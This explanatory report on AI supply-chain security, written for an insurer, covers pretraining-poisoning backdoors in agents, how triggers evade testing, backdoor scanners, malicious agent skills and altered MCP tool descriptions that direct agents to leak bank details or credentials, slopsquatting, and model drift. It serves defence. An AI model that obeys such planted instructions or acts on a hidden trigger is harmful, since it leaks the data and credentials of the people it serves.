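Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) reported a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address when a trigger appeared. In one version, the trigger was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might include in an ordinary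 request. In another, it was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it.

After pretraining, the models went through three stages of training on clean data, learning first to imitate good answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally to complete tasks that a program could check. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. With the folder path as the trigger, the attack succeeded against the largest model on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the punctuation marks as the trigger, the success rate after the third stage was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses.

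This answers part of the objection, because a harmful backdoor survived a realistic sequence of further training, but it does not show that 250 documents are enough to plant one. At 0.1%, the training data contained roughly half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 in a single training run, the punctuation marks worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not test the folder path at that level. Some attackers might accept such a low rate, since one success can give them control of a computer.

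The style of the poisoned text made a large difference. Documents that stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software repair, led to the 92.7% result, while documents that imitated a conversation with an agent reached only 3.2%. A filter that searched the data for stray chat transcripts would therefore have removed only the less effective documents.

Success with the folder path also rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a milder kind of poison, which made models prefer one company to a rival without any trigger. After pretraining, the poison had shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models. Instruction training reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion weights. The results may differ because clean training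 data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to correct the model's response to it, but neither group tested the other's kind of poison.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the biased claims about companies. The type of poison in the 250-document study may therefore be among the easiest to remove.

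### Why random tests miss a trigger

A backdoored model can score about as well as a clean one on ordinary tests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools to send out private data. The backdoors worked more than 94% of the time and lowered the models' scores on a standard test by less than 1%.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt per million. The probability that 10,000 independent random tests all miss it is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the insurer would need about three million tests. Even then, the insurer would detect the backdoor only if the model misbehaved on a test that contained the trigger and somebody recognised the misbehaviour.

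The chance that a test input happens to contain a carefully chosen trigger is less than one in a million. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10^22 different five-token sequences. The attacker knows which sequence is the trigger and can type it at any time.

Many backdoors are less precise than their makers intended, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted a backdoor with a five-token trigger in a small model and found that a single one of the tokens set it off about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor. The two-word triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* fired by mistake on 0.2% to 0.3% of harmless queries. At that rate, 10,000 random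 tests would set off the backdoor 20 to 30 times, and a tester who recorded every tool the agent used could notice. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

A backdoor trigger such as a company's name in a folder path might never occur in a public set of test questions but appear daily in that company's own requests. The insurer should therefore include past customer messages in its tests.

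If the system receives a million messages a month, it has about a 63% chance of encountering a one-in-a-million trigger each month. Hu and colleagues recommend controls that work whatever the trigger is, such as checking an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. The insurer already has such a rule for claims above £5,000, but it is only a sentence in the system prompt, which a backdoored model could ignore. Enforcing the limit in the payment software would be safer.

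### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some backdoors would escape any practical amount of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves this for a defender who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is all the insurer can do with its hosted model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature to the model, which then behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, so finding a trigger by testing would be as hard as forging one.

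They also proved a stronger result, in which a defender who has the weights and the training data still cannot detect the backdoor. Here the attacker tampers with the random numbers that training uses. The proof covers only certain methods that learn from randomly generated features of the data, and does not cover the way developers train today's language models.

Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge a signature in a realistic amount of time. They also assume that the attacker carries out the training or controls part of it. Someone who only posts documents on the web can neither add a signature check to the model nor choose its random numbers.

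*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can use only poisoned examples cannot get the same protection. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, and then responds correctly to triggers it has never seen. The training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples, so a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule were too hard to learn this way, the attacker could not have planted it by poisoning the data.

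Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when learning it was as hard as solving a cryptographic problem.

The defender in this proof needs access to the weights and a supply of known triggers, which the insurer would not have before an attack. The result applies best after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to block others of the same kind. The insurer cannot use it to check a model that has shown no sign of trouble. The result also means that a dishonest supplier who trains the model is potentially a worse threat than a stranger who poisons public data, because only the supplier could use the undetectable methods.

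### Scanners for language models

Attackers may not use cryptography to hide a backdoor, so an imperfect scanner can still be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

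The scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs and tries them in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model's answers less varied and very different from its usual ones. The model's internal calculations also show that it processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the candidates on these signs and tests the top ten.

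The researchers tested the scanner on models trained to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger. It detected 36 of 41 (88%), with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The researchers compared it with BAIT and ICLScan, two scanners published in 2025, on three families of the models trained to repeat a fixed sentence.

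| Backdoored models | Number | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The new scanner's developers ran this comparison themselves. BAIT's percentages do not match whole numbers of models, so they are best read as approximate. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers told it what the hidden behaviour was, which an operator would not normally know.

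Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even with a much lower rate, most of the models a scanner flags could be clean, because most published models presumably are. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one.

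A clean result is not strong evidence of safety either. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a hosted model, and the researchers tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It is designed for fixed trigger phrases, not for triggers that depend on context. All the backdoors in the tests came from fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up much of a small dataset. A model trained on 260 billion tokens that included 250 poisoned documents might not reproduce those documents as readily.

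Other researchers have tried to find triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour and wanted to find out what triggered it. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for the general subject of a trigger. For one model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, it suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so they would give an investigator a useful lead but wouldn't prove that the backdoor existed.

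A backdoor may be easier to recognise at the moment it acts. A probe is a simple program that learns to classify a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in laboratory models without any information about the trigger. They scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. An operator with such a probe could block the answer before anyone received it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria also identified known triggers almost perfectly from internal signals, but those signals did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off would not reliably disable the backdoor.

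### Fine-tuning, distillation and compression

Many operators adapt a published model before they use it, and a backdoor in the original may survive. The evidence on whether fine-tuning removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, and it had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, but the agents studied by Hu and colleagues kept theirs through three clean training stages. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one kind made them harder to detect. Specialised methods have removed backdoors more effectively in some laboratory models, but an insurer that fine-tunes a model on old claims letters cannot count on that training to remove a backdoor.

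*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model triggers the harmful behaviour. Such a model could pass every test as downloaded and turn harmful only after the operator had fine-tuned it, so the operator has to test the fine-tuned version too.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. Researchers have proposed this as a way to remove backdoors. If none of the developer's prompts contains the trigger, the teacher never displays the hidden behaviour, so the student has no direct example to learn from. But in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned examples in 100,000 were enough to teach the model a hidden behaviour, so a developer who used prompts from the public might pass on a backdoor even if only one in 1,000 contained the trigger. A bias that needs no trigger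 would probably pass to the student more easily, because it affects the teacher's ordinary answers.

Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely or deleting some of the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained backdoors into models whose original weights they had compressed to four or eight bits each, so low precision does not prevent a backdoor. Because they added the backdoors after compression, their results do not show whether an existing backdoor would survive it. Ordinary compression aims to preserve normal performance, so the operator has no reason to expect it to remove a behaviour that normal tests never reveal.

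Each of these processes produces a file with a new hash, so a warning that identifies the original model by its hash will not match the new version. To tell whether the warning applies, the operator needs to know which model the new version came from.

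## Skills and tools that AI agents load while running

The insurer can inspect a model or package before installing it, but an agent may load new components during a job. Some of these components are ordinary text containing instructions that the model follows.

Suppose the insurer gives its claims handlers an agent that can read claim files, write letters and prepare payments. A handler downloads written instructions for flood claims and adds them to the agent. One of the forty steps in the instructions is to copy the customer's bank details into a form on an outside website. The file contains no program, so a scanner like those that check pickle files would find nothing. The agent is already allowed to read bank details and open websites. Unit 42 points out that an attacker using this method needs no conventional exploit, because the agent acts through accounts it has already logged in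 to.

A model may refuse an instruction that looks like theft, so attackers disguise such instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious examples for testing scanners, describes how attackers present password reading as login setup and the collection of private files as context synchronisation.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model should treat only as information, such as a customer's email. A harness can warn the model not to follow instructions in emails, but it can't give the same warning about the flood instructions, because the handler installed them for the agent to follow.

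### What an agent skill contains

The flood instructions are an agent skill, which is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to perform a task. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025 and published the format for others to use. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two public registries listed 98,380 skills by January 2026. The registries found most of these by searching public code and did not vet them.

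A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, holds a short description and the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and other documents. *SkillProbe* (2026) explains that the harness loads a skill in three stages to save space in the model's input. The model receives the description at the start, reads the instructions when a task seems to match it, and opens the other documents only when the task requires them. Any scripts run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions.

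### How a tool server describes its tools

Agents usually reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. When the insurer's harness connects to the weather archive's server, it requests a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The harness adds these entries to the model's input, and the model relies on them to decide which tool to use and what to send it. The server then runs the tool and returns the result.

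The description might read "Returns the highest wind speed at an address on a given date". If the company behind the server, or someone who has broken into it, adds an instruction to include the customer's full claim history "to improve accuracy", the model may start to send it. Nothing has changed on the insurer's computers, because the harness fetched the new description from the server. Unless the harness kept the approved text and compared the two, nobody at the insurer would know about the change. Whoever controls the server could also leave the description alone and change what the tool does with the address.

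### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The best-known case involves ClawHub, a public registry of skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, messages and files. In February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on the site and found that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section, which listed a helper program that the user had to install first. The program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it came in a password-protected archive, which virus scanners can't open. Snyk (2026), another security company, describes how a similar skill worked. A user asked the agent to check Gmail. The agent read the skill, reported that it needed a utility, and passed on a link to the installer, which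 the user ran.

A few of the other skills did not rely on the user to carry out the attack. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, where OpenClaw users keep their keys, to an outside address. Another hid one harmful line about 180 lines into working code, and the line ran during an ordinary search.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. The malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

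Larger studies have found much lower shares of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues searched their 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches on isolated machines baited with fake passwords. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two researchers confirmed 157 of those as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) used automated analysis to flag 620 of about 150,000 skills, and human reviewers confirmed 400 of those flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report by Snyk, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) also provide counts.

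| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |

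The last row counts only skills that hid their purpose behind a legitimate-looking function. The low figures are lower bounds because Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds.

The share of a registry's skills that are malicious depends heavily on a few busy attackers. One attacker produced 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and *MalSkillBench*, which analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, also traces most of them to a few large campaigns. A registry's share can therefore jump in a week because one person ran a script. This makes it a poor guide to the risk of a particular skill that a handler picks.

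### Skills altered after publication

In July 2026 an attacker published harmless skills and changed them six days later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the attack back to 2 July, when somebody copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. On 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the genuine ones, appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel.

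On 11 July the attacker added a harmful setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only if Paperclip needed installing. The guide presented its method as the only supported one. It included a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys.

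The skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list that day, when six of them had 46,600 installs in total. By 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them, the family had passed 1.7 million. Roughly 97% of the installs therefore came after the change, which suggests a different sequence from the one in The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, which describes the attackers as waiting for downloads to pile up before they struck. The skills did gain a clean record while they were harmless.

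Zenity Labs does not know how many people those installs represent. An attacker can also inflate this kind of counter, as somebody almost certainly did for the fake Privacy Filter model.

The same attacker put two packages containing similar malware on PyPI, where outside researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The altered skills stayed up for three weeks. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both packages but would have blocked the skills for only the first three days.

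### Package names that models invent

An agent that writes software also chooses packages to install, and sometimes it chooses one that doesn't exist. The installation normally fails, but anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. An attacker who registers the invented name can supply harmful code under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

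*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is the most careful recent measurement of how often models invent package names. It gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked every package name in the answers against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions. In 2024 the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open-weight model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed. The new study's figures, from November 2026, replace higher ones in earlier versions, which had counted some correct code as errors.

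All five models invented the same 104 names, so a package registered under one of them could reach customers of four AI companies. Few people seem to be registering such names, however. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner about six months later. One of the 25 packages had carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

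The labs have released newer models since, and Churilov did not test agents that look up a package before installing it. TrendAI, a security company, reports that such checks reduce invented packages but do not eliminate them. Small models running on a developer's own computer may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) measured rates of up to 10% on routine programming, and 40% to 73% on questions designed to provoke the error.

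Checking that a package name exists also stops working once an attacker registers that name. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second test, which judges a package by its name and registry record.

An invented package name can spread through skills and similar files. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an unclaimed npm name, react-codeshift, which looks like a blend of two real package names. According to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), AI-generated instructions for agents had already spread the name to 237 code repositories, and real agents were trying to run it. A low rate of inventing names gives an agent little protection, because it will still install an invented package that its instructions contain.

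### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Choosing a real package doesn't guarantee that the right person published it. The LiteLLM attackers used a stolen long-lived token. npm's Trusted Publishing feature, available since July 2025, lets maintainers publish without one. A maintainer registers a GitHub repository as the package's source. When that repository's release process runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for publishing permission that expires within minutes.

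Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a package's repository by its name. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Zorz (2026) explains that GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the token, but npm did not check that number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish to the package without stealing anything. Abandoned account names on Hugging Face created the same weakness for models.

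According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw affected only packages that the maintainer had never published from the registered repository. Bloom counted more than 1,500 of them, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

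Bloom reported it on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. An unused registration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. In April, GitHub (2026) had already announced that it would add permanent numbers to the identity that repositories present to cloud services, because recycled names were a risk there too.

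On 1 June, attackers exploited a related weakness, using a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 Red Hat packages containing a program that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm accepted the releases through Trusted Publishing and that they carried valid provenance.

Agents make such flaws more serious because they can install more packages than anyone is likely to review by hand. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) gives Bloom's estimates, based on dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting their dependencies.

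### Whether review before installation is enough

Review catches many malicious skills because most of those found so far are crude. *MalSkillBench* describes them as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. An employee who carefully read one of the ClawHub skills, a video summariser, would probably have questioned why it needed a password-protected program from an unknown source.

Automated review is less reliable. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, one scanner detected 8.7% of the malicious skills. Another detected 84%, but 43% of the skills it flagged were harmless. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already scanned their skills or claimed to check them.

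*Context Matters* (2026), a study of 238,180 skills, reports that the registries' scanners flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Every count in the table above is far below 46.8%, so most of ClawHub's flags are probably false alarms. An insurer that refused every flagged skill would exclude almost half of ClawHub's catalogue.

Even a perfect reviewer would have approved the Paperclip skills on 5 July. Reading a skill also misses anything it fetches later. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* notes that a harmless-looking skill can direct the agent to download a malicious one. Zenity (2026), the company behind Zenity Labs, offers a free service that runs a skill on an isolated machine, with fake passwords as bait, and records what the agent does. This can expose a hidden download, but only if the test triggers it and the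 attacker's server is already sending something harmful. Zenity sells agent security, so it has an interest in the conclusion that reading a skill is not enough, but the Paperclip dates support that conclusion.

Review before installation is therefore enough only if someone reads every file in the skill, the agent runs exactly those files, and nothing in them fetches code or instructions from elsewhere. Few hosted tools can meet the last two conditions, because their code runs on someone else's server.

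### Remedies and their costs

An operator can meet the second condition by keeping its own copy of each approved skill and letting agents load only those copies. A copy of the Paperclip skills from before 11 July would not have received the harmful setup guide. The insurer would also miss corrections, so if the claims form changed, the agent would keep filling in the old one until somebody reviewed a new version of the skill. A copied skill that downloads a program each time it runs is still exposed to whatever the server sends.

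For a hosted tool, the operator can save only the description. The harness can keep a hash of the approved text and block the tool whenever the text changes, until a person has read the new version. But even a spelling correction would block the tool. This is a small nuisance with two tools, but an agent with two hundred would often stop in the middle of a job, and staff would probably start approving changes without reading them. The check also cannot detect when a server changes the tool's behaviour but keeps the old description.

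Narrow permissions limit the damage even when nobody notices the attack. The Paperclip malware looked for keys on the user's computer, so it could have stolen little from an agent on an isolated machine with no keys. The insurer could let its agent read only the claim it is working on and contact only the weather archive and the repair-cost service. It could also restrict installations to an approved list of packages, which would block both invented package names and unfamiliar real ones.

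These limits make an agent much less useful, because it can no longer install a tool it unexpectedly needs or look up a builder's website, and an employee has to grant access for each new kind of task. The limits also don't stop a malicious skill from abusing the agent's legitimate powers. A claims agent has to read claims, so the skill could still make it recommend paying a false one.

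## Drift when the world changes and the model stays the same

An insurer's claims system could make more mistakes over time even if no attacker got in and no component was replaced. Its model was trained on past examples, and the weights stay the same while courts reinterpret policies, customers buy new kinds of equipment and fraudsters adopt new methods.

### Data drift and concept drift

Suppose the insurer adds a small model that predicts whether a claim is fraudulent. Let x be the information about a claim and y be whether the claim is actually fraudulent. Data drift is a change in P(x), which describes how common each kind of claim is. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which describes how likely a particular kind of claim is to be fraudulent.

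Data drift and concept drift can each happen alone. A radiology review, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, gives an example of each. If the average age of a hospital's patients rises, a model that reads their scans receives more scans of old people, which is data drift, but a given scan still means what it meant before. Concept drift occurs if the hospital changes its rules about which marks on a scan count as signs of disease, because some of the right answers change even when the patients and scans are the same. For the claims assistant, a rise in questions about home batteries would be data drift. A court ruling that "storm" includes hail would be concept drift, because it would change the right reply to an identical message about hail.

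Researchers also write about a shift in P(y), such as a rise in the overall fraud rate. The overall rate is an average of the fraud rates for each kind of claim, weighted by how common each kind is, so it can change only if the mix of claims or the fraud rate for some kind of claim changes.

The terms vary between sources. Data drift is also called virtual drift or covariate shift, and concept drift is also called real drift. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a study of malicious Android apps, uses "concept drift" for shifts in the apps' features, which is closer to data drift. Conversely, guidance from the NSA and its partners lists a change in how inputs relate to outputs as a cause of data drift. The difference matters because an operator can detect data drift, but not concept drift, by looking at inputs alone.

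### The population stability index

Banks and other financial companies commonly measure data drift with the population stability index. The analyst sorts inputs into categories and compares each category's share in a reference period, p, with its share now, q. The index is the sum, over all categories, of (q − p) ln(q/p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose 50% of the insurer's claims last year were for storm damage, 30% for leaks and 20% for theft, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%.

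| Kind of claim | p | q | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0535 |
| Leaks | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Theft | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.0839 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.137 |

When a share falls, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so a fall in one category cannot cancel a rise in another. The index is zero only if every share is unchanged.

A common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. By that rule the insurer's shift is not significant, even though theft's share of claims has risen by three-quarters. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that such thresholds have no theoretical basis and no known error rates.

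The result also depends on how the analyst defines the categories. If the insurer had put storm damage and theft into one category, that category would have held 70% of claims in both years, and the index would have been zero. If a category was empty in the reference period, as home batteries might have been, the formula has no finite value. Analysts usually replace the zero with a very small share, and the index then depends on the share they choose.

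A statistically significant result on a formal drift test doesn't show that the drift matters, because with enough data these tests detect differences too small to affect anyone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered to the business.

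### A fraud model whose inputs do not change

Suppose that three repair firms issue 50%, 30% and 20% of the invoices in the insurer's claims, and that the fraud model misjudges 2% of each firm's claims. The smallest firm then starts fitting second-hand tiles and billing for new ones. Customers send in the same claims as before, and the invoices show the usual work at the usual prices, so the model keeps approving the claims. It now misjudges 30% of that firm's claims.

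The shares are still 50%, 30% and 20%, so the population stability index is zero. The index would also be zero for the model's other inputs and for its scores, because identical inputs produce identical scores. But the overall error rate has risen from 2% to 7.6%, with an error rate of 2% on 80% of claims and 30% on the other 20%.

Solozobov simulated this kind of change using real records of 590,540 online card transactions made over 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then ran label-free monitors, which do not use the true answers, on five later periods. The monitors tracked the model's inputs, scores and confidence. In one test, Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate. By the last period, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it caught with the share of its alarms that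 were correct, had fallen to 0.008, compared with 0.142 without the relabelling. The monitors' readings were identical with and without the relabelling, so they detected the change in none of the five periods.

In another test, Solozobov left the labels unchanged and added random noise to three of the inputs. The monitors detected this in all five periods. In the first, the measure of input drift was already at its maximum, but F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. The monitors therefore gave a strong alarm when the model was fine, although they had given none in the earlier test when it became useless.

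The first result was inevitable, since a monitor that never uses the true answers cannot react to a change in them. The experiment shows what such a failure looks like but does not estimate how often it happens. The model was also weak from the start, with an F1 of 0.133. The limit is general, however. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that a method without labels can detect concept drift only if the inputs also change. Fraudsters have good reason to avoid changing the inputs, because they want false claims to look like honest ones.

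Some commercial tools estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If the model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, the tool estimates that 90 are right. This works only while the model's confidence matches its accuracy. After the repair firm changes its tiles, the fraud model becomes less accurate on that firm's invoices but its confidence stays the same, so the estimate is too high when the insurer needs it to detect the drop.

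### Detectors that track errors

The alternative is to compare the model's answers with the true ones. A well-known method is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which keeps a running error rate and signals drift when the rate rises about three standard deviations above its earlier level. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes DDM as the first method to have separate levels for a warning and for drift. If the fraud model has made 2% errors over 10,000 claims, one standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points, and DDM signals drift at roughly 2.4%. Once the true error rate jumped to 7.6%, the running rate would reach that level within several hundred more claims.

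These detectors can raise false alarms. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested several detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through, and on streams with no change. At its standard settings, DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the streams with no change. Error-tracking detectors also cannot show which kind of drift caused the errors. A detector that tracked only inputs found data drift after 1,000 examples but missed every case of pure concept drift.

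Oda's own method measures the two kinds of drift separately, and it made no mistakes in 40 runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%, and the streams were much simpler than insurance claims. The method also needs true answers to detect concept drift. When Oda delayed the answers by 1,000 examples, detection came 1,000 examples later, after 2,300 instead of 1,300. A delay of 2,000 pushed it to 3,300.

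In fraud work that delay is long. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that a shop learns of a fraudulent card payment only after the cardholder notices it and complains to the bank. Payment companies often wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model, according to Solozobov. If our insurer decides 100 claims a day and waits 120 days, it will have decided 12,000 claims before it learns whether the first decision was correct. At 5.6 extra errors per hundred claims, that is about 670 more wrong decisions.

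*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes answers that arrive late from answers that the operator gets only for some cases, depending on what the model decided. The second kind can give a false picture of the past, which late answers do not. If the insurer inspects only the repairs that its model flags as suspicious, nobody will look at the second-hand tiles, because the model trusts those invoices.

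The remedy is to inspect some claims at random, regardless of the model's output. In 200 randomly chosen repairs, the insurer should find about 4 model errors if the error rate is 2%, and about 15 if it is 7.6%. That difference is large enough to reveal the tile fraud within weeks. A rise from 2% to 3% would go undetected because it would add only about two errors to the sample. Inspecting 200 roofs is also expensive.

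### Evidence that models decay

In the broadest early measurement, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. Performance declined as the models aged in 91% of the combinations.

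Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets without sudden changes, yet some models still failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then failed quickly, while a simple linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but does not fully explain. This slightly overstates the case, because a model with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so its average error can rise only if the inputs or the right answers change. The study does show that the same change can ruin one model and leave another accurate, and that an engineer may not be able to predict from the data which will fail. The 91% figure includes models that decay slightly and models whose errors rise and fall with the seasons, so it does not mean that nine in ten models become useless.

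Malware detection is a harsher test because malware writers try to evade the detector. Haque and colleagues collected 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees.

| Apps in the test | F1 score (out of 100) | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged |
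|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held back from training | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The last column is the most worrying for an operator because false alarms became rarer as the detector decayed. Anyone who judged the detector by users' complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving.

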